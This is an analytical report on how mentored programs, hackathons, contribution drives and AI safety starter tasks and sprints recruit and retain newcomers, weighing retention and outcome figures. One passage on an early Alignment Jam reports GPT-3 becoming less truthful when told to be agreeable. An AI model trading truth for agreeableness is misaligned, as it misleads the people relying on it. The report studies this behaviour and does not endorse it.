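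The program's own history shows that interns can finish without staying on as contributors. In 2006, GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, received 181 applications for GSoC, and none appeared to be from women. It responded by offering a few summer internships for women. All the interns finished, but none continued with GNOME. In 2010, Marina Zhurakhinskaya revived the idea as the program that became Outreachy. The new program helped interns make a first contribution, and she arranged for them to meet people before conferences. Karen Sandler, who helped found Outreachy, said in the keynote that interns from the new program became core contributors to GNOME. This suggests that social ties helped, although GNOME had also changed in those four years.

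The 80% comes from a 2019 survey of former interns. According to other Outreachy material, 219 of the 590 people who had been interns by then responded (37%). If 80% of them were contributing, that is about 175 people. The share among all 590 would be 30% if none of the other 371 were still contributing and 93% if all of them were. It is probably well below 80%, because people who have left open source have less reason to answer a survey about it. In an earlier attempt described by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the writer emailed 244 former interns and got only a little over 70 replies.

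The survey figure is also not comparable with the 15% of GSoC students who were active after a year. Outreachy's alumni reported their own activity, and a contribution to any open-source project seems to have counted, whereas Silva and colleagues looked for commits to the original project. A former Wikimedia intern who now writes documentation for Debian would count as retained in the Outreachy survey but not in the GSoC study.

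According to Outreachy's slides, 44% of employed alumni contribute to open source as part of their job. In the talk, the speakers instead described this as 44% of the interns who still contribute, which is a different group. The slides match the survey.

Outreachy had reached 1,097 internships by the time of the keynote, so nearly half of its interns had joined too late for the 2019 survey. In its review of 2023, Outreachy (2024) announced an updated study for 2024, but it does not seem to have appeared. In 2026, the program's home page still used the 2019 results, which left out seven years of interns. A new survey would be especially useful now that Outreachy has dropped its regular group chats, because it could show whether later interns lose touch more quickly.

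### Is staying in one project the right test?

A host project can reasonably judge a mentored program by whether newcomers stay. Maintainers spend many hours mentoring a newcomer, and a lasting colleague is the most valuable thing they can get in return. But the programs also have other aims. Silva and colleagues list five goals Google set for Google Summer of Code (GSoC): producing code that benefits everyone, inspiring young developers to take part in open source, helping projects find new developers, letting students do work related to their studies, and showing them what real software development is like. Only the third is mainly about recruiting for the host. A student who leaves after three months and uses the experience to get a first job has still met several of the others.

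Outreachy exists to make open source more diverse, so it matters to Outreachy that interns stay in open source, but not that they stay with the project that hosted them. If an intern moves to another project, the host loses a contributor but Outreachy has still succeeded. An intern who leaves open source altogether may have gained a career, but does not make open source more diverse.

Anna e só, one of Outreachy's organisers, is a good example. In the keynote, Anna described being a partially sighted mechanical engineering student with no prospect of finding a job at home. An internship in the December 2017 round led to a place on the team that runs the program. A count of commits to the original project would miss this. Other former interns have returned as mentors, making up 30 of the program's 191 mentors in 2023, according to Outreachy.

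The evidence on careers is no better than the evidence on retention. In the 2019 survey, 61% of former interns had found jobs in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but many might have done so anyway, since they were skilled enough to win a competitive place. For a master's thesis, *Advancing More Inclusive Tech Careers*, Dwomoh (2023) surveyed 67 former Outreachy interns and 34 other people. The former interns rated themselves slightly lower on career confidence (an average of 3.70 out of 5, against 3.89), clarity of goals, networking and learning. This doesn't mean that Outreachy harmed them, because Dwomoh sought out people already working in technology for the comparison, and they had largely achieved what the interns were hoping for.

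Outreachy's selection process could provide much better evidence on whether mentored programs produce lasting contributors. In 2023, 764 applicants had 3,439 contributions merged while competing for places, so hosts got a lot of usable work before paying anyone. Of the applicants, 121 became interns, leaving at least 643 who had produced code or other work that a project accepted but did not get an internship. Researchers could follow both groups for two years and record their jobs and their public contributions to any project.

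Interns would still have been stronger than the average rejected applicant, so mentors could name two finalists whenever they found it hard to choose and draw lots between them. With about 120 pairs, this could reveal a large effect, such as 15% of interns still contributing after two years against 5% of the other finalists. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the 2.5 points that Ouf and Guizani found would take around 2,400 people in each group. Outreachy is far too small for that, but GSoC could reach that number in a few years if enough hosts agreed to take part.

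## What remains after a hackathon or a contribution drive?

A mentored program takes months of an expert's time, while a hackathon lasts only a few days and a contribution drive needs little from its organisers beyond prizes and publicity. Hackathons and drives also leave less behind. Most hackathon projects stop within a week, and only about 4% to 7% show any activity after five or six months. Other developers reuse some of the code, and many participants report new skills and contacts, but researchers have rarely compared them with similar people who didn't attend. Thousands of people made their first pull request through Hacktoberfest, a yearly contribution drive, but maintainers received so many worthless ones that the organisers stopped rewarding pull requests in 2026.

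### From theme to judging

*How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (Falk, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces hackathons to Silicon Valley in the late 1990s. Organisers set a date, judging criteria and often a theme, such as health or sustainable energy. Participants suggest ideas and form teams, either beforehand or on arrival. They typically have about 48 hours to build something they can demonstrate, and then a panel of experts usually awards prizes.

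Mara might spend a weekend at a hackathon on family history. She suggests a tool that estimates the year an undated photo was taken, and two strangers join her. By Sunday afternoon it works on the 12 photos in their demonstration, but nobody has tested it on any others.

A two-day hackathon is too short for some subjects. CodeLab, a university student group, noticed that teams working with data usually produced only simple analyses, so in 2019 it ran a longer event called DeepHack. According to *The Journey of CodeLab* (2025), 176 people registered for 50 places. CodeLab selected 55, of whom 48 took part and delivered eight projects.

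Whether an event succeeded depends on its aim. In *A Typology of Hackathon use*, Halvari, Suominen and Jussila distinguish four uses of hackathons: designing something, crowdsourcing, learning and building a community. Companies may also be looking for people to hire. If Mara's team abandons its tool on Monday, a sponsor who wanted a product has lost its money, but Mara loses nothing if she came to learn machine learning.

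### Most projects stop within a week

In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020) followed 592 projects from 73 in-person hackathons held in April and May 2018. They found the projects on Devpost, a website where organisers advertise hackathons and teams post their work. Six months later they checked each project's GitHub repository, which stores its code and history, for new commits. About 35% of the projects had at least one commit after the event. The share fell to 17% by the sixth day and to 3.55%, about 21 projects, after five months.

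A larger study had similar results. McIntosh and Hardin examined 11,889 projects from American student hackathons in 2018 and 2019, all affiliated with Major League Hacking (MLH), a company that supports such events. *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (Wilson, 2021) reports that 77% of all commits came within the first week, and 7% of projects had any activity six months after the event.

These figures miss some surviving projects, because teams sometimes move their code to a new repository and a finished tool may need no more commits. They also include projects that nobody uses, because a single corrected typo counts as activity.

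Maillart, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Diplomacy*, are more optimistic, arguing that hackathons lead to long-term production as well as short bursts of work. Their dataset covers 184,652 projects, but the software development records come from only 7,643 of them (4%), which average more than 440 events each. These projects are probably unusually active, so they reveal little about a typical one.

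More than half of the teams that Nolte and colleagues studied had concrete plans to continue, but having such plans made no detectable difference to whether they did. However, after the first week, teams that planned to find users, raise money or start a company were about 42% less likely to stop at any given time.

Teams were more likely to keep working during the first week after a hackathon if they had written code before the event, used many technologies or won one of a few prizes at a large hackathon. The prize may have encouraged them, but a project good enough to win would probably have attracted more work anyway. Among projects that outlasted the first week, those with the most frequent commits during that week tended to stop sooner. The researchers suggest that these teams were polishing a prototype, perhaps to show to employers.

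The paper also reports that teams with more diverse skills were less likely to abandon a project in the long run. The reduction is about 20% for a typical difference between teams (one standard deviation, or 0.18 points on the diversity scale). The paper's figure of 71% is for a one-point increase, but no team scored above 0.8. Even the 20% estimate is uncertain, because only about 100 projects lasted beyond the first six days and the researchers tested 18 factors on them. With that many tests, about one factor would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

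### Where the code comes from and where it goes

Code can outlive the project it was written for. In *One-off Events?* (2022), Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues traced the code of 22,183 Devpost projects through a database of public open-source software. They counted each version of a file separately, so a file with three saved versions counts as three.

| When the code first appeared | Share of file versions | Share of lines |
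|---|---|---|
| Before the hackathon | 85.6% | 78% |
| During it | 9.1% | 8% |
| Afterwards | 5.3% | 14% |

Most of the older code came from ready-made libraries, which is sensible when a team has two days. The teams wrote 581,579 file versions during the events, and 28.8% of these later appeared in another project. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could detect only exact copies and missed any file with even one changed comma.

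Much of this reuse is modest, though. Almost 60% of the hackathon projects had no code reused. Of the reused files, 58% went only to small projects, with at most two developers and one star on GitHub, and 9% reached a large one. Reuse also peaked soon after the event, perhaps because participants copied the code into their own projects or passed it to people they knew. If Mara puts her date-guessing code into the photo sorter the following week, that could count as reuse.

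The study found that 1,368,419 projects reused hackathon code, but that only 8.85% of the reused files went to more than one project. If both figures are right, about 15,000 files must account for at least 1.2 million of those projects, an average of more than 80 projects per file. Files copied that widely may well be standard set-up code that somebody happened to save first at a hackathon.

Code reuse declined over the first few months, then continued at a low, steady rate for the two years that the researchers tracked. Only about 15% of surveyed participants whose code others had reused knew about it, although the surveys had a usable response rate of just 2.8%. Most participants were satisfied with their project but didn't expect to continue it.

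One obstacle to reuse is a missing licence, which takes a minute to add. Of the 21,509 projects whose licences could be checked, 82% had none, so by default nobody else had permission to use the code. Projects with an open-source licence were more likely to have their code reused, though careful teams probably add licences more often, which would explain part of the difference.

### What two surviving Microsoft projects had in common

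Pe-Than, Nolte and colleagues watched five teams at Microsoft's 2017 company hackathon for *Corporate hackathons, how and why?* (2020), and interviewed members before the event, just after it and four months later. Two of the projects had continued by then, one from a team of strangers and the other from a group that already worked together.

Both teams had met several times beforehand to plan, and their leaders had shown the idea to possible customers. Members worked on tasks that matched their skills or learned something close to their own field. They had a first version by the end of the second day and spent the rest of the time polishing it. Both leaders hoped to advance their careers, and they presented their projects to other departments afterwards. Each project resembled a product that Microsoft already had or was planning.

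Another team did most of the same things but failed. Its managers had promised developers for the project, then decided it might attract more customers than they were ready for.

Two of the five teams succeeded, so any trait that exactly two teams share has a one-in-ten chance of matching the successful pair by luck. Long interviews uncover many traits, so some of these matches will be coincidences. The link between seeking users and success is the most believable, because the much larger Devpost study found something similar. That study also gives some support for matching tasks to skills.

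A project can continue without its creators. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes what appears to be an early account of the same five teams. About 70% of the members intended to continue, but none of them was going to work on the two surviving projects, which other groups at Microsoft were taking over.

Participants can also benefit from a hackathon when their project doesn't continue. Three participants moved to new positions soon after the hackathon and gave it some of the credit, and one of them came from a team whose project had stopped. That team had struggled because its members wanted different things. One worked long hours to engineer a proper connection to other Microsoft products, until the leader discouraged the work because the demonstration wouldn't use it. Another was embarrassed that the demonstration ran on fake data. Trying an unfamiliar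 role is a good reason to attend a hackathon, but it makes a lasting product less likely.

### Papers and tools from scientific hackathons

Scientists have more reason to continue, since a weekend's work can become a paper. *Science hackathons for developing interdisciplinary research and collaborations* describes a first event with five projects. When its organisers wrote their account, one paper and one book chapter were under review, a second paper was at the journal enquiry stage, and a third was nearly drafted. The fifth project had released software that was actively maintained.

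So every project had led to something, though no journal had yet accepted a paper. The organisers were reporting on their own event and had arranged funding for follow-up meetings. They recommend contacting team leaders every month because, in their experience, a science hackathon rarely produces a finished result on its own.

Returning to the same problem also seems to help. *Hacktive Matter* (2025) reports on three annual hackathons about active matter, which is material whose parts move by themselves. The events produced BARCODE, a working software package for analysing videos of such material, and each year's results also led to publications and conference talks. Three events with one goal are more like a slow research project than a single weekend, which may be why they produced a usable tool.

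Learning is harder to measure. *Hack Weeks as a model for Data Science Education and Collaboration* (2017) reports that at three week-long events in 2016, 86% of participants in astronomy, 94% in geoscience and 76% in neuroscience agreed at least somewhat that they had learned new topics, tools or methods. These figures are self-reported, and someone who learned only a little during the week could still "somewhat agree".

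Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of what a hackathon produced. *Ten simple rules to run a successful BioHackathon* notes that many journals and some preprint servers don't accept reports of unfinished hackathon work. Biology hackathon organisers therefore launched their own preprint server, BioHackrXiv, in 2020. A preprint there is evidence that a team wrote up its work, but not that other scientists found it sound or useful.

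### What would participants have done that weekend?

None of these studies compares attendees with similar people who didn't attend. A programmer who gives up a weekend to write code probably writes code on other weekends anyway, and a scientist who joins a hackathon may already be looking for collaborators. Falk and colleagues cite a review of 87 articles, most of them case studies that cannot separate causes from correlations. The review suggested comparing two hackathons that differ in only one feature, such as who the judges are.

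That would help organisers improve their events, but it wouldn't show whether the events are worth holding. Assigning places by lottery would show this, as it would for the mentored programs. DeepHack could have used a lottery, since it turned away 121 of the 176 people who registered, though several events of that size would have to pool their results.

The studies of continuation also have short follow-up periods of four to six months, and the one study that lasted two years tracked files rather than people. Wilson points out that many participants come to meet people and learn how to work on shared code, and neither shows up in the project's repository. The little evidence on recruitment is discouraging. Nolte and colleagues cite research that found few attendees kept contributing after events meant to bring newcomers into communities such as Wikipedia.

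*How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, says that most participants may not want to continue and advises organisers to find and support those who do. This advice seems right. If two of eight teams are already looking for users, an organiser with four hours to spare should probably spend them on those two.

### Four pull requests for a T-shirt

A hackathon mostly takes up its participants' own time, but a contribution drive creates work for maintainers who may never have agreed to take part. The cloud company DigitalOcean started Hacktoberfest in 2014. According to GitHub's *Hacktoberfest* (2015), participants had to open at least four pull requests during October on any open-source projects hosted on GitHub. DigitalOcean then sent them a free T-shirt, even if no maintainer had accepted the pull requests.

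Hacktoberfest gave a T-shirt to anyone who opened enough pull requests, so a trivial change counted as much as a useful one. The domenic.me blog reports that maintainers labelled 3,712 pull requests as spam in 2019. The real number was surely higher, since many maintainers would have closed bad pull requests without labelling them.

The problem became a public dispute on October 1, 2020. A maintainer quoted by InfoQ (2020) and his colleagues had closed 11 spam pull requests on one project that day. He called the event a "corporate-sponsored distributed denial of service attack", meaning a deliberate flood of requests that stops a service from working. Each pull request had notified the project's 485 followers, for a total of 5,335 notifications. If each took five seconds to dismiss, together they took more than seven hours of people's time. DeVault (2020), in *Spamtoberfest*, showed a friend's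 list of 11 notifications, nine of them spam, and argued that mentoring, as in Google Summer of Code, would do more good than T-shirts.

Maintainers had few defences. They could use a GitHub setting to keep new users out, at first for only 24 hours at a time, but this also blocked genuine newcomers.

### What 100 pull requests cost

Suppose a drive brings 100 pull requests to a project, and the maintainer spends 15 minutes on each. That is 25 hours of work, and the benefit depends on how many of them she can merge.

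*GitHub-OSS Fixit* (2020) describes a university course that required students to fix real bugs. They submitted 214 pull requests, and maintainers merged 93, or 43%, which is a realistic rate for serious beginners. In a bad October, Priya might merge only 5%. The review times and the 5% are assumptions.

| 100 pull requests from | Merged | Time for each rejected one | Priya's total | Time per merged one |
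|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious beginners | 43 | 15 minutes | 25 hours | 35 minutes |
| Obvious spammers | 5 | 2 minutes | 4.4 hours | 53 minutes |
| People sending plausible but wrong code | 5 | 15 minutes | 25 hours | 5 hours |

Obvious spam is irritating but takes Priya fairly little effort, because she can close it at a glance. Plausible code that turns out to be wrong takes her nearly six times as much effort for each useful result, because she has to read it before she can reject it.

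The sender does none of this work. Under the original rule, someone could earn a T-shirt with four one-word edits made in ten minutes, while maintainers spent anywhere from eight minutes to an hour dealing with them. A bigger prize would have attracted more people without giving any of them a reason to do better work.

### From opt-in to no pull requests at all

DigitalOcean (2020) changed Hacktoberfest's rules two days after the complaints. From October 3, new pull requests counted only if maintainers had opted their project in by adding the topic "hacktoberfest" to its repository. A maintainer also had to accept each pull request by merging it, approving it or adding a special label. Projects that didn't want to take part no longer had to do anything, and one-word edits counted toward a T-shirt only if a maintainer accepted them.

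Requiring pull requests to be accepted works only as long as failed attempts take the sender some effort. If maintainers accept 5% of someone's pull requests, that person needs about 80 attempts to get four accepted. Few people would write 80 by hand for a T-shirt, but generating them with an AI tool might take an evening, and maintainers would have to deal with the 76 that fail.

The organisers also tried a smaller reward and a higher target. In 2024, participants earned a digital badge for up to four accepted pull requests, according to Hacktoberfest's *About* page, and DigitalOcean's *Hacktoberfest 2025* (2025) set a target of six. Neither change solved the problem. MLH's *Hacktoberfest 2026* (2026) describes maintainers burning out under low-effort submissions, which AI made worse. The organisers haven't published figures, so it isn't clear how much of the burden fell on projects that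 had opted in.

MLH and DEV, an online community for programmers, managed the 2026 event with DigitalOcean. Pull requests no longer earned anything, and Hacktoberfest's *Common questions* (2026) gives spam as the reason. Participants instead went to one of more than 300 local events, some of them one-day hackathons, or joined online challenges, mostly about building with openly available AI models. They could earn stickers for completing activities.

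This spares maintainers, but people can now take part without contributing to an existing project. Ouf and Guizani found that about one in ten of the more persistent newcomers from earlier drives became core contributors, so some projects may lose future core contributors. The size of that loss depends on how many of those newcomers would have come without the promise of a T-shirt, which nobody has measured.

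## How have AI safety groups used starter tasks and mentored projects?

AI safety groups have had the clearest success with starter tasks in software, where a newcomer can rebuild a published test of AI models and learn within days whether it works. They have also published research problems graded by difficulty and run mentored programs for people with no research experience. Both the problems and the programs attract newcomers, but their results are much harder to judge. Two years after the best-known list of problems appeared, people had recorded some work on about 14% of them. In a summer program with no budget, 70% of participants stayed to the end, but most of the program's published papers aren't about safety.

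### Rebuilding a published test

Inspect Evals is an open collection of evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how safely they behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created it with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented it from the start as a collection of community contributions.

Until May 2026, a newcomer could begin by taking an evaluation from a research paper and rewriting it for Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. Maintainers opened issues for the evaluations they most wanted and answered questions from anyone who took one. They also ran five-week groups for volunteers, which *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes. One manager looked after five to ten volunteer engineers. After a week of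 onboarding, each volunteer wrote a plan covering what the evaluation measures, how to score it and how to check the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began, and volunteers then worked in pairs to test each other's code.

The contributor also had to show that the new version gave the right answer by running a leading AI model on it and getting within 5% of the published score. Few beginner tasks in ordinary software have such a clear target, but a correct version can still miss it. Running a model costs money, so contributors often tested a random part of the evaluation, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the questions. Suppose Mara rebuilds a large evaluation on which a model scored 50%, and she can afford 100 questions. Even if her code is perfect, chance alone will put her score more than five percentage points off about 27% of the time. Researchers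 also fail to report some settings that affect the score. Maintainers therefore treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and Abbas and colleagues report that this happened fairly often.

Similar projects use parts of the same method. lm-evaluation-harness, another collection of evaluations, asks anyone adding a test to compare their results with published ones. NVIDIA's garak is a tool that looks for weaknesses in language models. Its guide, *Contributing to garak*, points newcomers to a list of good first issues and asks them to leave a note on the one they choose so that nobody else starts on it.

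### When reviewing became the bottleneck

By September 2025, Inspect Evals had more than 90 evaluations and too few people to maintain them. Arcadia Impact's funding request, *Inspect Evals*, reports that users and contributors had complained about slow replies, so the maintainers set a target of answering each pull request within three days. To meet their targets even 80% of the time, they needed at least 68 engineer-hours (apparently per week), but they expected to have fewer than 45. Donors gave the requested $50,000, which was meant to cover only a few months.

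The maintainers have accepted no code for new evaluations since May 8, 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. The collection had passed 120 evaluations by then, and checking each new one thoroughly was no longer practical. Contributors now keep an evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to a fixed version. Automatic checks confirm that the version exists, and the AI model Claude checks that the evaluation can run, matches its description and does nothing malicious. Most other quality checks only produce information for users and don't block a submission.

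This makes it easier to share an evaluation but gives newcomers less to learn from. Acceptance now means little more than that the evaluation runs and is what its author claims, whereas it used to mean that somebody had compared the scores with published ones.

Newcomers who want a proper review can still fix existing evaluations. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, as of May 2026, they open an issue, assign it to themselves, add tests for any substantial change and run the evaluation on a few samples. If the fix could change scores, they also raise the evaluation's version number. They can expect a review in a couple of days.

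The Inspect Evals guide encourages contributors to use AI agents, while LLVM bans AI tools from its beginner issues. Inspect Evals does require a human to review and test the code before submitting it, and to write any replies to human reviewers themselves. This policy is reasonable for a project that mainly needs working evaluations, and the replies still give reviewers some idea of whether the contributor understands the change.

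The number of outside contributors is unclear. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source projects, counted 155 people who had opened pull requests for Inspect by about autumn 2025. That number includes the institute's own staff and doesn't cover Inspect Evals, a separate project.

Some newcomers have stayed for a long time. *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* describes Duong's first open-source contributions, made during a four-week project for a 2024 course on AI alignment. A later progress report, Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, is almost certainly by the same person and describes seven months of work and 56 merged pull requests across Inspect's projects, 25 of them in Inspect Evals. Another volunteer, Matt Fisher, joined Arcadia Impact's engineering group in July 2024 and became the main engineer on Inspect Evals six months later.

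### Connecting a new model to TransformerLens

Duong worked on TransformerLens, a library that lets researchers inspect and change a language model's internal state while it runs. It is used for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Developers name and arrange those parts differently in each family of models, so the library needs a separate adapter to identify them in each family.

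Writing an adapter is a good starter task. TransformerLens' *Contributing* calls the work mostly bookkeeping and gives newcomers a template, a step-by-step guide and dozens of existing adapters to copy from. The contributor finds each part in the original model's code, matches it to the library's standard name, and adds rules for any numbers stored in a different layout. An automatic test suite then compares the adapter's outputs with the original model's. Unlike Mara's test with 100 questions, this check doesn't depend on a particular draw of questions.

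In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) thanks many contributors but doesn't say how many. Larson started contributing in autumn 2025 and was the library's primary maintainer by February 2026. This is weak evidence for starter tasks, because people with backgrounds like Larson's and Fisher's would probably do well in any project that answered their messages. Larson had worked as a software engineer for ten years and already knew the previous maintainer from another job, and Fisher had 20 years of experience.

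Writing adapters may not remain a beginner task for long. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft them, and hopes to automate the work eventually. Researchers would get new models sooner, which is the purpose of the library, but newcomers would lose a task that is unusually easy to check.

### Two hundred problems, graded by difficulty

In December 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda applied the same idea to research by publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each problem has a grade from A, the easiest, to D. One A problem is to train a tiny model to sort lists of numbers and work out what method it has learned. A C problem is to find out how larger models add two-digit numbers. A D problem is to explore "deep double descent", a pattern in which a model's errors can fall, rise and fall again as it grows.

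A reader turned the list into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, with columns for finished work and for people who had started on a problem. The spreadsheet let newcomers sort the problems by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating others' work.

Manifold's prediction market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) let people bet on what share of the 200 problems would be solved. When it opened in July 2023, 12 problems had work listed against them. It closed at 14%, or about 28 problems, counting work done before 2025.

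Despite its title, the market counted any problem with work listed in the spreadsheet, whether or not the problem was solved. Some entries are explicitly partial, such as preliminary results from a hackathon. But the count left out work that people never reported to the spreadsheet's owner.

The easy problems were much more likely to have work listed. Among the first 98 problems in the spreadsheet in September 2025, 8 of the 13 rated a plain A (62%) had work listed, compared with 11 of the other 85. In the study by Hoshikawa and colleagues, only 27% of good first issues drew a newcomer's pull request. The comparison somewhat favors the spreadsheet, which includes unfinished work by people of any experience. At least seven more of the 98 problems had somebody's name beside them but no result, and three of those people had signed up in 2023.

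The list also aged quickly. In July 2024, Nanda added a note that it was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable guide to what was worth working on. The list didn't include sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into more understandable pieces, which Nanda by then considered one of the more interesting areas. Nobody removed the old problems from the spreadsheet, the way a maintainer can close stale issues in a software project, and people were still signing up for problems in April and May 2025.

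Sorting a list is still good practice for a newcomer, even if no researcher needs the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers including Nanda, is a more recent guide for newcomers who hope to advance the field, though it surveys the field rather than setting beginner exercises.

### A summer program with no budget

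Some groups offer mentors as well as lists of problems, so that newcomers have someone to answer their questions. The program most similar to Google Summer of Code is the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), which has no connection with the company OpenAI. EleutherAI, an online community that does open AI research, first ran it in August 2025. Its members had noticed that many people who joined the group's chat, often with no research experience, wanted to help but had no obvious way to start.

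The organisers of the program, which had no funding, expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. They accepted 142 people for 12 projects, so at most 28% of applicants got in, compared with 7.5% for Google Summer of Code in 2026. Two projects stopped after the first week. At the end, 99 participants (70%) were still active.

If the two abandoned projects were average in size, they had about 24 members in total, more than half of the 43 people who dropped out. Backing up each mentor might therefore improve completion more than choosing applicants more carefully. The 70% completion rate doesn't measure retention, but EleutherAI reports that some participants kept working on their projects for several months.

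SOAR led to at least four papers at conference workshops, which are smaller and usually less selective than the main conference. For most of the participants involved, it was their first publication. The four papers have 27 authors in total, so at most 19% of the people accepted to SOAR co-authored one of them. The share is probably lower, since some authors may be mentors. Other projects produced a Python package and a website.

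Only one of the papers is close to AI safety. It describes a way to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The others cover continuing a piece of piano music, compressing audio, and AI models' difficulty with spatial relationships in images. EleutherAI never described SOAR as purely a safety program, and only its safety-related work supports citing it as a way into AI safety.

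The 2026 edition seems to have been smaller. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lists 16 projects with room for 26 to 71 people. Each project lasts five weeks and takes 6 to 30 hours a week. Three are listed under safety and nine under interpretability, though several of the nine are about astronomy. So far the program has led to three workshop papers, two of them on astronomy. The third is about finding a more efficient way to choose prompts that keep a model from learning unwanted behavior during training. EleutherAI has not yet published how many people applied or finished.

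### AI Safety Camp and SPAR

AI Safety Camp puts applicants into teams that each work on a project with a research mentor. It accepted team applications from November 13 to 29, 2026. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, by a researcher who interviewed participants and mentors, puts the work at about a hundred hours, close to the length of the smallest Google Summer of Code project. According to AI Safety Camp, 130 people worked on 26 projects in one edition, an average of five per team. Working in teams lets each mentor help more newcomers than one-on-one mentoring would.

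SPAR also matches applicants with mentors for research projects, but on a larger scale. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026, on subjects ranging from detecting deception inside AI models to rules for companies that make DNA to order.

Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) repeats an estimate from a post on the forum LessWrong that part-time remote programs of this kind accept roughly 20% of applicants, while selective full-time programs accept 3–10%. The full-time programs can also pay much more. MATS, the best known, offers $1,250 a week for 12 weeks. But a part-time program may be much easier to fit around a job or children.

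Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* has the best outcome data for the camp. It used surveys and tracked what participants did afterwards, and found that 5–10% of them plausibly become AI safety researchers, or about 7 to 13 people from a camp of 130. The organisers give a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. If the lower cost goes with the higher success rate, the camp spends about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, compared with $8,000 for an Outreachy intern.

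That would be very good value if the camp caused those careers, but some of the 5–10% would surely have found another way in, and people are not very good at saying in surveys what they would have done otherwise. The camp's organisers also paid for the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community. An independent study would be more convincing. Counting researchers also treats them all as equally valuable, when a few may well produce most of the useful work.

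One of SOAR's 2026 projects built on research from SPAR's spring 2026 program and led to the workshop paper on choosing prompts. Its mentor, Avyukth Nilajagi, had signed up for a beginner's problem (rated A) on Nanda's list on New Year's Day 2025, and within about 18 months he was mentoring other people. Organisers hope for this kind of progress, but signing up on a holiday suggests that he was keener than a typical newcomer.

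SOAR may offer a better way to measure a mentored program's effect. Its organisers rejected more than 350 people in a review they call "somewhat chaotic". If their choices were partly arbitrary, comparing accepted and rejected applicants after a couple of years would be informative, though less so than the lottery suggested for Outreachy.

### Who accepts a research result?

A newcomer who fixes an evaluation usually hears within days whether the fix is acceptable. Pull requests to Inspect itself closed in about 24 hours on average. In research, there is often no one like a maintainer, who both checks the work and has a use for it.

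| Task | How to tell whether it worked | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a test for Inspect Evals, before May 2026 | Scores match the published ones | A maintainer |
| TransformerLens adapter | Outputs match the original model's | A maintainer |
| Problem on Nanda's list | The newcomer's own experiments and argument | Nobody has to |
| SOAR project | Depends on the project | The mentor, and perhaps workshop reviewers |

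The spreadsheet's owner approved entries to add a link, without confirming that anyone had solved the problem. Workshop reviewers do evaluate the work, but they normally judge the written paper without rerunning the experiments. Their verdict can also take months, and a newcomer may spend that time building on a mistake. One paper from the August 2025 program appeared at a workshop the following year.

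Merging gives contributors a quick answer, but merged code can still be faulty. When Arcadia Impact asked for feedback in September 2025, eight staff at the British and American government institutes that test AI models replied in detail. The problems they and other users reported included evaluations that crashed and others that gave wrong results without warning, even though these had passed review. Some users ran their own checks because they didn't trust the code.

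Some research tasks can have the advantages of software tasks. In one 2026 SOAR project, newcomers repeat a published experiment on sparse autoencoders, which gives them a known result to check against before they investigate why a later study disagreed. In another, they package their experiments for Inspect so that other researchers can run them. Several projects also set a fallback in advance, such as a useful dataset if the theory remains incomplete, or a write-up of negative results. Newcomers then have something to show after five weeks even if the original idea was wrong, which in research is often nobody's fault.

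## How does an AI safety research sprint work?

A research sprint gives newcomers a weekend to produce something they can show, compared with five weeks for a SOAR project. Anyone can sign up. Teams spend about 48 hours working on a question about AI safety and writing a short report. Judges score the reports, and the organisers invite a few of the best teams to continue. Apart Research, a nonprofit that has run more than 50 sprints, uses them largely to find people worth mentoring for longer. Two groups of local organisers published costs of $35 and $104 per participant, but those figures leave out most of the labour.

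### From seven projects to 234

Apart called its first sprints Alignment Jams, after alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The first, announced in *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon* and held in September 2022, was partly a test of whether a hackathon could produce real research results, make participants more confident as researchers, and bring many people into the field. Participants studied language models from the outside, by asking them questions and examining the answers. This suited beginners because it took little programming, and the organisers supplied ready-made scripts and credits for OpenAI's models.

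*Results from the language model hackathon* (Kran, 2022) reports that 15 of the 29 people who signed up took part, and that they submitted seven projects after 44 hours. One team presented GPT-3 with false statements such as "Eggs are vegan" and found that it was less truthful when instructed to be agreeable as well as truthful. Another raised a model's accuracy on one type of reasoning question from 35% to 81% by adding "Let's think step by step", a phrase that other researchers had already introduced. These findings are small, but they were feasible in a weekend because each needed only a set of questions and a count of the answers.

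More jams soon followed, on interpretability and on testing AI systems. Alignment Jam (2023) held one in January that lasted 48 hours, gave participants a report template and pointed them to Neel Nanda's list of 200 problems. By mid-2024 Apart had renamed the events Apart Sprints.

The events are now much larger. A sprint on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects, and one on responding to AI incidents that September drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Apart Research's *About* page lists more than 8,700 participants in total. That total probably includes many people who signed up but submitted nothing, since the January sprint had about seven participants per project and teams are usually much smaller.

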